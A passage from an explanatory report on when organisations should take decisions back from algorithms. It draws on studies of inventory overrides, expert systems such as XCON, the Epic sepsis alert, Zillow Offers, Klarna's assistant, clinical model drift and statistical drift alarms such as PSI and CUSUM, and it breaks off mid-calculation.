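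On average, the overrides reduced profit by 5.77%, but they increased it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market. The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority. The pattern was the same when the researchers assumed higher or lower storage costs.

The tool had no sales history for new parts, but the merchants had information it lacked because they talk regularly to manufacturers. Manufacturers see early demand before parts retailers do, because the owner of a car under warranty gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer.

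This is the closest field test of the idea that the best delegation boundary moves as a product's demand becomes predictable, and the results support it. However, Kesavan and Kushwaha compared different products at different stages rather than following one product as it aged, and they did not test what happens when demand for a mature product becomes unpredictable again. The merchants' contacts may also matter as much as the lack of data, so when a shock surprises suppliers too, merchants may have no better information than the tool.

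In a second experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, gave merchants at a spare-parts chain a different kind of discretion. They could change the demand forecast, but an algorithm then used it to set the stock. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone. The average squared forecast error, scaled for the number of stores, shows where the merchants' changes improved accuracy:

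| Products | Automation alone | With merchants' changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth-stage | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High-margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low-margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The increase for low-margin products was not statistically significant. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growth stage. Merchants also changed the forecasts for about 80% of the established products, with no overall gain in accuracy. These changes raised profit on high-margin products but made no clear difference to the rest. Merchants changed forecasts for 82% of the high-margin products and 79% of the others, so the override rate gave almost no indication of where overrides were useful.

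Kesavan and colleagues also derive a condition for when changes improve a forecast. If ε is the error in the algorithm's forecast and η is the merchant's change, then

variance of the new error = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Changes made without useful information are uncorrelated with the algorithm's error, so the covariance term is zero and the changes only add noise. Changes reduce the variance only if the covariance is below −½ var(η). To meet this condition, the merchant has to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, reliably enough to outweigh the added noise. A merchant with some useful information can still fall short and make forecasts worse. In the experiment, the changes added 2,361 to the variance and had a covariance of −2,065 with the algorithm's error, for a net reduction of about 1,768.

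Overrides reduced average profit in the first experiment and raised it in the second. The reason isn't clear, because the merchants made different decisions in each. One plausible explanation is that in the second they contributed what they knew about demand and left the stocking calculation to the algorithm. If so, a company may do better to divide the steps of a decision between people and the algorithm than to give people a veto over the result.

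### Overrides that come from bias or incentives

Some overrides follow a regular pattern unrelated to better information. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals at three stores of a European supermarket chain. After adjustment for other factors, staff were 1.9 percentage points more likely to order less than the system proposed if the product had recently sold out, from a base of 8.6%.

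The likely cause is that staff equate sales with demand, as a simple reordering system does. Modern systems can estimate the sales lost while the shelf was empty, so their correct proposals look too large to staff. When staff cut an order, the estimated chance of a stockout was 37% if the product had recently run out and 15% if it had not.

The paper then uses data from two other stores to simulate rules for blocking such cuts. Staff there had made 842 cuts, of which 154 led to stockouts. Blocking only the 128 cuts that followed a recent stockout would have prevented 51 of those stockouts, with an estimated benefit of about four times the cost of the extra stock. Blocking all small cuts would have prevented more stockouts but lost money. The finding on small forecast adjustments therefore does not apply directly to orders, and a company should check its own records before it blocks overrides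 by size.

Incentives can also produce overrides. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, found that supermarket managers consistently ordered earlier than an automated system advised. Such managers may have incentives that differ from the system's goal of minimising costs, or may think the system leaves something out. Steady overrides may therefore mean that the system has omitted a cost from the start, rather than that the problem has changed.

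Managers at the fashion chain Zara who departed more from an algorithm's recommended clearance prices earned less from the sales, according to IESE Business School (2023). Their habit of watching stock levels helps explain the result.

*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, by Choi, Forker and colleagues in FM magazine, describes outside pressure on managers at a car-parts retailer. Managers were no more likely to override a model for independently owned stores than for company stores, so the override rate alone would not have revealed this pressure. But 37% of their overrides for independent stores were downward, against 7% for company stores, because the independent owners wanted to tie up less cash. These overrides made stocking decisions worse.

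### Overrides during the demand shock of 2020

In 2020, the pandemic changed demand far more abruptly than anything in these experiments did. Blue Yonder's *New study provides insights into how retailers have responded to COVID-19*, which covers research with the University of Warwick, reports that retailers needed people to intervene because existing processes could not keep up. Blue Yonder sells supply-chain software, so it has an interest in how retailers interpret this finding.

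In an interview with Modern Materials Handling, a trade magazine, a speaker named Hull said that store managers saw products selling unusually fast and placed special orders to get ahead. When many stores did this, the distribution centre quickly ran out, and its planners had to override their own orders to suppliers. Hull added that retailers with AI ordering systems detected the increase in sales faster and reacted automatically.

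People first overrode the systems because customer demand had changed, but many later overrides were responses to shortages that earlier overrides had helped cause. A company that counted every override as an independent warning would have overestimated the change in demand. Neither account compares the results of the overrides with what would have happened under the systems' own orders, so they don't show whether people did better.

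The shock also damaged the data that a company would use to find out. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) points out that recorded sales differed greatly from actual demand when shelves were empty. It recommends retraining models frequently and combining people and models where data are scarce. It also suggests dividing the history into periods and choosing a weight for each, rather than discarding all data from before the pandemic.

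### When a rising override rate is a sign of drift

None of these studies tracked an override rate through a known change in demand to see how soon the rate rose. But they do suggest what a company should check before treating a rise as a warning.

A high adjustment rate means little by itself, because rates vary significantly from one setting to another, as Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov note. In the study by Fildes and colleagues, the rates at four companies ranged from about 8% to 91%. The retailer with the 8% rate had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week, so its low rate probably reflects a lack of time. It is more useful to compare a team's rate with its own past rate, counting only the cases that someone reviewed.

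Even then, chance causes large swings. If the shop's buyer reviews 100 orders a week and normally overrides 20, the number will fall between about 12 and 28 in most weeks, even if the market doesn't change. The rate can also rise because a new manager intervenes more often, or because staff lose confidence in an algorithm after one visible error, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Fildes and Goodwin heard from a consultant that people in review meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, before they tire. A longer agenda could therefore lower the rate.

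Drift is a more likely explanation when the extra overrides are large, go in the same direction and involve products that have something in common, such as a supplier or a region. It is also more likely if several people made the overrides independently and gave reasons that others can check. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

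The best evidence that the model has missed a change is that overrides have started to outperform its original recommendations. Suppose the buyer changes 20 forecasts a week, and the buyer's versions are normally off by about 12 filters, compared with 10 for the model's originals. If the model's error rises to 18 while the buyer's stays at 12, the model has probably missed a change, even though the override rate hasn't changed. If the rate doubles but the buyer's versions remain less accurate than the model's, the extra overrides are mostly noise. When the shop can't see what would have happened under the model's recommendation, it would have to ignore a random share of overrides and follow the model instead. It should do this only where mistakes cost little and are easy to reverse.

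A steady override rate does not prove that nothing has changed. At the retailer that Choi and colleagues studied, the odds of an override were only about 6% higher for parts with volatile demand than for stable ones, although managers' judgement was more valuable for the volatile parts. Staff may also be as slow to notice a decline as people were in the laboratory. A company that wants to keep using overrides as evidence under full delegation needs someone to keep reviewing a sample of cases, and it will still need alarms based on the model's own errors.

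## What happened to deployed systems when their task changed

Histories of deployed systems show how organisations acted on evidence that a task had changed, and how long they took. The longest histories concern expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge, often as if-then rules. For newer systems, the record is mostly a few withdrawals that attracted public attention.

### Expert systems after five and ten years

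Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used telephone calls to find out what had become of a subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive.

Gill found that so many systems were short-lived mainly because of managerial problems, not technical or economic failure. Users did not accept the system, developers left, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities shifted.

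Some of these causes do more damage when the task keeps changing. The filter shop can lose the programmer who wrote its reordering rule without harm as long as demand and delivery times stay the same. Once the supplier moves abroad, the shop has to rewrite the rule, and nobody there knows how. Some of the failures that Gill attributes to management may therefore have begun with a change in the task.

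*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is much more positive. It found published records of 440 expert systems in use, many of which had cut a task from days to hours or less. But companies tend to write about a system while it is new and working, and seldom publish again when they switch it off. Gill's catalogue probably had the same bias, but Gill followed up five years later.

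Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2003), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight systems that Nokia's research centre developed between 1986 and 1990. They had worked on the systems and chose only successful ones, so the survival rate cannot be generalised, and the paper is more informative about how the systems survived.

| System | Task | Outcome by about 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
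| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | In use, developed further by a separate company |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface in use |
| DXLib | Finding technical documents | In use |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Moved to another company, possibly in use |
| MATIAS | Analysing farm loan applications | Possibly in use |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Ended around 1997 |
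| CabCon | Designing cables | Trial use ended in 1996 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | Ended around 1992 |

Some systems, such as RFT and Nokia Planner, survived as decision support, and people went back to making the decisions. Nokia wanted RFT to design circuits using rules collected from experienced engineers. The developers found it fairly easy to build a prototype but extremely difficult to keep the rules up to date, and the engineers' goals changed during the design work. Nokia Planner could schedule a project automatically, but its users mostly moved the tasks around by hand.

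Nurminen and colleagues used these histories to challenge earlier advice that expert systems need a narrow scope and a stable environment. They argue that a narrow system may do better than an average expert within its limits. But if the task changes slightly, perhaps because of a new technology, the system may no longer cover it at all. A broad system that only drafts partial solutions is less vulnerable to such changes, because an expert completes its drafts.

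The evidence for this is limited because only DMG and MATIAS had a narrow scope. DMG lasted about four years, but MATIAS may still have been running after about fifteen. Most of the knowledge in MATIAS was already written down in loan policies and regulations, which probably made it easier to see what needed updating.

The two narrow systems were also highly automated and intended for non-experts. Nurminen and colleagues observed that such users rely on the results more or less blindly and have little interest in checking them or little ability to do so. A bank clerk who can't analyse a farm loan without MATIAS is unlikely to notice that its rules are out of date, so the organisation needs someone else to watch for changes.

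### XCON and the cost of keeping a decision delegated

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, delegated a decision to AI for years, although the task kept changing. Its customers could choose from many components, and some orders combined incompatible parts or left out an essential one. Technical editors checked the orders, which caused a bottleneck.

A rule-based program called XCON, originally R1, took over this work. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that it worked out what to add or substitute in each order, then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical system should fit together. DEC's manufacturing organisation used it regularly from January 1980.

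XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived at DEC. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that seven years later it had 6,200. About half of them changed every year, which works out to about 12 rules every working day.

DEC had an advantage over most organisations facing drift, because the changes came from its own products. It knew when it was about to sell a new disk drive, and its engineers knew which cabinets the drive would fit. The task changed constantly but stayed structured, and DEC struggled mainly to put what its engineers already knew into the program in time.

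The programmers couldn't control when products changed. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a similar system at AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast as DEC's. If a configurator can't handle a new product on the day it goes on sale, the company can't use the configurator to produce valid orders for that product.

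DEC also had to train people to maintain the program. *R1 and Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, describes a maintenance group made up mostly of engineers without expertise in AI. Nobody in the group knew the language McDermott's team had used to write the program. The group needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon University, where McDermott worked, before it could take over. When DEC introduced a related system for its sales staff, the XCON group had no time to maintain it as well. The company then set up a training programme with 14 weeks of teaching and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

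By 1987, as Soloway and colleagues report, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. One likely reason is that rules interact. A new rule may apply in situations its author did not consider, or change a fact on which an older rule depends. A set of n rules contains

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs that could conflict. For 750 rules, that makes about 281,000 pairs, and for 6,200 rules about 19.2 million. The number of rules grew eightfold, but the number of pairs grew 68-fold. Most pairs never affect each other, but a maintainer has to know which ones do. In Nurminen and colleagues' experience, changing one value in one rule took a thorough understanding of the possible effects, and nobody could test every path through a large set of rules.

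DEC responded by dividing the rules into modules, so that each maintainer could specialise, and by rewriting XCON in a new language called RIME. If 6,200 rules form 20 equal modules that do not affect one another, the number of pairs of rules to consider falls from 19.2 million to under a million. AT&T instead kept its product knowledge in a separate database, written in a language that automatically flagged many inconsistencies. Wright and colleagues, who built the system, report that this design made it quick to update.

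The break-even calculation should include this upkeep. In a stable environment, the filter shop saves $3 on each order by delegating, but it places only 12 orders a year. An hour of a programmer's time could cost more than the $36 the shop saves in that year. A chain that saves the same amount on each of 20,000 orders a day gains $60,000 a day and can afford a maintenance team. As one would expect, all eight Nokia systems handled highly repetitive work.

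### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that often kills. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's hospital set it to alert staff at a score of 6. The hospital used the model to choose which patients to flag and left treatment decisions to doctors and nurses.

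In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off, and staff then had to recognise sepsis without them. The hospital's committee on clinical AI made the decision. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee, said nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable", according to Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

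Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues gave the committee's explanation in a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is concept drift, because the same symptom now pointed to a different illness.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Each row covers one week, measured from the first COVID-19 case.

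| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the loss of those healthier patients explains part of the rise more simply than drift does. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share from 9% to only about 14%. It could not have raised the number of alerts, which went up by 43%.

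The additional alerts may still have been correct, because the new patients were very ill. More than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the claim that it got worse is based on the judgement of the people who ran it. They also pointed out that accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that hospitals' procedures for responding to an alert were designed for bacterial sepsis. The committee could therefore have been right to switch off the model even if its accuracy had not changed.

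The weekly figures also suggest that tracking the share of patients with an alert would have revealed the change sooner than counting alerts. One week after the first case, the number of alerts was slightly lower than before, but the share of patients with an alert had already risen above its earlier range of 9–10%. These figures are averages for 24 hospitals, and the changes varied more at smaller hospitals.

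Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the original version was triggering alerts at Michigan again before a second version replaced it in about November 2024. Finlayson and colleagues had written that the committee "decommissioned" the model, but the model was only paused.

Bringing back the old model was questionable, because it had performed poorly even before the pandemic. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Given a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76–83% on this standard measure, and chance would give 50%. The model flagged almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those had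 sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a later evaluation of 77,000 patients that helps explain the gap. The model scored 87% when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but close to chance when they used only data from before doctors had ordered tests or started treatment. Its inputs included antibiotics, so its accurate alerts apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and those that followed a prescription gave doctors no new information.

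*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports similar trouble at other hospitals. In two county emergency departments in 2023, the original version of the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Michigan paused the model within a month when the alerts became unbearable, but didn't replace it until 2024. Staff find it much harder to ignore a burden they feel every hour than a low accuracy rate that has been there from the start.

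Epic's second version, which each hospital tuned on its own past patients, scored 82% at Michigan and up to 92% elsewhere. It beat the original at all four health systems in the study. Michigan would still get many false alarms, because at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of the patients flagged there had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get too many alerts.

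The four health systems kept the old model running silently after the change, which let them compare both versions on the same patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

### Zillow's exit from buying homes

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business used algorithms to help set cash offers, then renovated the homes and sold them some months later. Whether an offer was profitable depended on the home's future price, which is harder to estimate than its current price.

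House prices rose exceptionally fast in the first half of 2021, then slowed. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In October it stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, and blamed a backlog of renovations. About two weeks later, in its 2 November letter to shareholders, it announced that it would close its home-buying business. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce.

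Management said the forecasts were the main reason. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected, and that growing the business further would make its earnings too volatile.

Scale makes this kind of error dangerous. Suppose a company owns 10,000 homes worth $350,000 each, and its forecasts are typically wrong by 5%. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the typical error on the whole $3.5 billion is about $1.75 million. If the whole market is 5% below the forecast, the errors don't cancel and the company loses $175 million. A model can therefore look accurate when tested on individual homes and still expose the company to a very large loss.

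But poor forecasts do not explain why Zillow bought so many homes so quickly. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had raised offers above the algorithm's prices to win more sellers. If that is right, people overrode the system in the direction that turned out to be more expensive. In October, Zillow also cited a shortage of workers and contractors, which delayed sales and left the company exposed to the market for longer.

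Zillow's competitor Opendoor bought about 15,000 homes in the same quarter and stayed in business, which suggests that the market alone does not explain Zillow's failure. But Opendoor lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose, so Zillow may have been right to leave even if it had managed the business badly. The public record does not show how much of the failure came from the model's errors and how much from the managers' choices, so the case is weak evidence for either explanation on its own.

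Zillow stopped buying homes, so nobody took over the decision after the withdrawal. It kept publishing its free price estimates, where a mistake costs the company far less. In 2022 it agreed to let sellers on its site request offers from Opendoor.

### Klarna's partial return to human agents

In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna launched a customer-service assistant built with OpenAI's technology. A month later, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11.

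In May 2025, about 15 months after the launch, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people for remote customer-service work and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Siemiatkowski attributed the decision to Klarna having pursued the wrong goal, which it then changed, rather than to a change in customers' questions. A check for drift would not have found that the goal was wrong. The assistant may also have handled simple requests well and difficult ones badly from the beginning, which an average satisfaction score could hide. Another possible explanation is that Klarna, which was preparing to list its shares in New York, wanted better publicity about its service.

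Klarna's AI assistant went on handling most chats after the company added a way to reach human agents. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. The press widely reported the change as a reversal, but Klarna had returned only a small share of the work to people.

### Telling sudden change, slow change and poor fit apart

The pandemic affected many models at once, so it offers a rare chance to see how common problems were. The Bank of England surveyed banks in August 2020, and about a third reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. The resulting article, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, suggested that large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays, had forced banks to recalibrate their models.

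The banks were assessing their own models, and some may not yet have known how well those models were working. A borrower on a payment holiday doesn't miss payments, so a credit model that wrongly approved the loan could look correct for months. Despite the trouble, about half the banks said that machine learning and data science had become more important to them.

When a task changes slowly, there is rarely an obvious moment to act. Finlayson and colleagues give several medical examples in their letter. As more patients took statins, which lower the risk of heart disease, older models of that risk became inaccurate. Higher payments for treating sepsis led hospitals to record the diagnosis more often. A routine software update may change how a records system defines a variable, so the model receives a different input under the same name. Clinical models also lose accuracy gradually, and researchers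 have measured how fast.

An organisation can do part of what DEC did and identify changes of this kind at their source. A hospital's IT department knows when it will update the records system, just as DEC knew when it would launch a new drive. A pandemic comes without advance notice, so the hospital depends on people or alarms to detect its effects.

An organisation can mistake poor fit for either kind of change, because it may notice the poor fit only when something else prompts a closer look. CabCon never suited its task, and would have disappointed even without a change in the cable business. Nokia needed such a wide range of cable structures that the rules could not generate satisfactory designs, and without a graphical interface users found the designs clumsy to correct.

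An organisation can often tell poor fit from drift by testing the system on records from before the suspected change. If the sepsis model had done well on patients from 2018 and 2019, the pandemic would have been the likely cause of its problems in 2020. But it did badly on those patients too, so a return to normal conditions would not have fixed it. An organisation may be able to hand decisions back to the old system once a temporary shock has passed, but it needs to replace or drop a system that never fitted.

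The test works less well for Zillow. A forecasting model can do well on years of steadily rising prices and be badly wrong when prices turn, because the old records contain few turning points. If a model did well on past data, its later failure could therefore come from untested conditions as easily as from drift.

### Abandoned public-sector algorithms and the cases nobody reports

Governments leave more public records than companies when they drop a system. *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. Some agencies acted because they doubted a system's effectiveness, and others acted after legal challenges, critical reviews, or pressure from journalists and campaigners.

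In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 cases, not all from government. They found a common process that ran from discovering a harm, through diagnosing and publicising it, to negotiating and deciding to stop. People outside the organisation often drove this process. In the Michigan case, by contrast, the nurses who received the alerts could complain directly to a committee that could switch the alerts off. People wrongly accused of benefit fraud because of an algorithm usually have no such committee. In some places, the law now also requires organisations to suspend a system that poses a serious risk.

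Neither collection can show how often deployed systems fail, because both include only systems that someone abandoned. Johnson and colleagues count only cases in which an organisation abandoned a system because of actual or potential harm, so they leave out a program that a council dropped because its only developer had left. Gill's results suggest that such endings may be common. The collections also contain little about slow change, which rarely leads to news stories or court cases.

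Public accounts of companies withdrawing systems have the same bias towards failures. Zillow had to explain a large loss to its shareholders, but a retailer that spots a change in demand, takes back ordering for three weeks, then returns it to the system has no reason to tell anyone. Successful withdrawals may therefore be much more common than the public record suggests, and so may systems that kept making poor decisions unnoticed. An organisation can avoid this bias in its own records by listing every system when it goes into service and checking on each one after a fixed period, including those nobody complained about.

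## Measuring drift in deployed models and testing the alarms

To check on a system after a fixed period, an organisation needs a record of how its cases turned out. Hospitals keep such records routinely, so most of the good measurements of how models decay come from medicine. The models in these studies mostly estimate a risk, and staff make the decision, but a system that decides alone often relies on the same kind of estimate.

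### Correct rankings with wrong probabilities

Suppose a model estimates three patients' risks at 10%, 20% and 40%, but their true risks are 5%, 10% and 20%. It ranks the patients correctly, but every probability is twice as high as it should be. Discrimination is a model's ability to rank cases, and calibration is the accuracy of its probabilities. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC, on which the Epic Sepsis Model scored 0.63 at Michigan.

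Whether the wrong probabilities matter depends on the decision. A hospital with one free intensive-care bed can still give it to the patient at highest risk, but a hospital that treats everyone with a risk above 15% will treat two of the three patients instead of one.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they overestimated that risk. The overestimate grew for the regression models and stayed small for the machine-learning models.

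*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* adds that the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over those years. When a risk falls for everyone, a model can still rank patients correctly while every probability it gives becomes too high. The paper also describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% at the start, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% at the end, when the actual rate was 2.8%.

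Several studies from 2026 find a similar pattern. Williams, Sinha and colleagues built a model that predicts which emergency patients an Australian hospital will admit, and ran it on six later years of records (*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*). Kopanitsa followed four systems in everyday use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months (*Validation is not enough*). Two other papers each apply an old model to later population surveys: *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, on severe tooth loss, and *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*.

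| Model | Period | AUROC | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital admission | 2016–17 to 2018–23 | 0.860 to 0.875 | Average gap between predicted and actual rates rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points |
| Patient deterioration (Kopanitsa's System A) | Before deployment to month 6 onward | 0.82 to 0.78 | Slope fell from 1.01 to 0.71 |
| Outcome risk from scans (Kopanitsa's System D) | Before deployment to month 6 onward | 0.86 to 0.79 | Slope fell from 1.03 to 0.89 |
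| Severe tooth loss | 2016 to 2024 | 0.864 to 0.850 | Actual cases fell from 101% to 79% of the number predicted |
| Suicide attempts | 2015 to 2023 | 0.859, then 0.852–0.860 | Actual cases were 83% of the number predicted in 2017, 102% in 2021 and 90% in 2023 |

The Australian model was meant to help plan beds, but a manager can't work out how many beds to prepare from a correct ranking of patients alone. From 2018 to 2023, its forecasts were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, when the hospital admitted roughly 62 patients a day. The error was close to zero in 2016 and 2017, but Williams and colleagues had built the model on those years, so that figure understates the error to expect on new data. The range across later quarters, from 0.5 to 13.1 beds, is better evidence of decay. Retraining every six months cut the average error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better.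 Even the retrained models' bed forecasts became less accurate over the six years.

In Kopanitsa's figures, the ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means high estimates are too high and low ones too low. During the first six months, System A's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the decline later. System D lost more of its ranking ability than the other three systems. The results come from a single organisation and show decay without maintenance, because Kopanitsa excluded systems that the organisation had retrained or adjusted.

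The suicide score shows a risk of correcting a model too readily. Its 2017 estimates were too high, and multiplying them all by 0.83 would have fixed them. But the original score was almost exactly right in 2021, so with that correction the actual number of cases would have been 24% higher than predicted.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive-care patients, distinguishes two kinds of drift. In level drift, the average risk changes but the relative importance of the inputs does not, so resetting the model's baseline is enough. In structural drift, the importance of the inputs changes and the model needs refitting. In the Polish data, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between the earlier and later years. But the model as a whole showed only level drift, because many of these changes cancelled out. An organisation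 that checks each input's effect separately may therefore conclude that it needs a new model when resetting the baseline would be enough.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest alarm compares recent inputs with those from the test period. It needs no outcomes, so it can work from the first day. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into groups and adds up the following over all groups:

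PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the filter shop used to run promotions in 10% of weeks and now runs them in 30%. Weeks with a promotion contribute 0.22 to the index and weeks without one contribute 0.05, for a total of 0.27. By convention, a total above 0.25 counts as a large change.

The index would be 0.27 even if customers responded to promotions exactly as before and the forecasts were still good. If a rival halved the shop's sales but the shop kept its old schedule of promotions, the index would be zero. Input alarms can therefore detect covariate shift, harmful or not, but they miss concept drift unless it also changes the inputs.

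Both weaknesses show up in tests. For the Australian admission model, the PSI of the patient's presenting complaint was above 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters. It was that high even in most of 2018, when the old model still did about as well as its retrained versions, so staff would soon have ignored such an alarm.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a mental-health classifier became less accurate. Alarms on its 22 inputs went off occasionally both before and after the change, and their frequency was unrelated to the amount of drift. Part of the problem is the number of inputs, because if 22 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 68%.

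Input alarms did better at seven Toronto hospitals. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients to test an alarm for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The alarm compared the model's outputs for new and old patients, without using patient outcomes. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and the model's performance fell for several groups of patients after those changes. It did not go off when two hospitals upgraded a third blood test. It also missed COVID-19 when the researchers pooled the pandemic months, but with a moving window of 14 days it detected a shift in April 2020. A window that is too long can dilute a sudden change so much that the alarm misses it.

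Technical records can also give an early warning. In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs and delayed data were associated with worse calibration much more consistently than changes in patients' age or sex were. Laboratory results that arrived too late for the model were a typical problem. The association may not be causal, but a hospital can count missing inputs as soon as they occur, at almost no cost.

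Some methods estimate accuracy itself without waiting for outcomes. One of them, confidence-based performance estimation, uses the model's own probabilities. If a model is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, the method estimates that 90 are right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates typically become too optimistic when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, because the model's probabilities are then wrong.

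*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models as the warning sign, and reports few false alarms when a shift is harmless. But no method that uses only inputs can detect a change that leaves the inputs exactly as they were. The organisation needs outcomes to detect that kind of change.

### A CUSUM test on reordering

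An organisation that knows how its cases turned out can count errors directly. It could test every week whether the error rate is significantly above normal, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every week, has a 93% chance of going off at least once in a year when nothing changes. Sequential tests account for repeated checks, so people can look at the results after every case.

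A popular one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954. Suppose the filter shop has grown into a small chain whose system makes 50 reordering decisions a day. An error is an order that leaves a shop out of stock or badly overstocked. Normally 2% of decisions are errors, and the chain wants to know quickly if the rate reaches 8%. Each outcome changes a score by the logarithm of how much likelier that outcome is at the higher rate:

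- An error adds ln(0.08 / 0.02) = ln 4, or about 1.386.
- A correct decision adds ln(0.92 / 0.98), which subtracts about 0.063.

The score cannot fall below zero, because otherwise a long run of good decisions would build up credit and delay the alarm. It takes 22 correct decisions to cancel one error. At the normal rate, about 49 correct decisions come between errors, so the score keeps returning to zero. At the higher rate, only 11 or 12 come between errors, and the score rises by an average of

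0.08 × 1.386 − 0.92 × 0.063 ≈ 0.053 per decision

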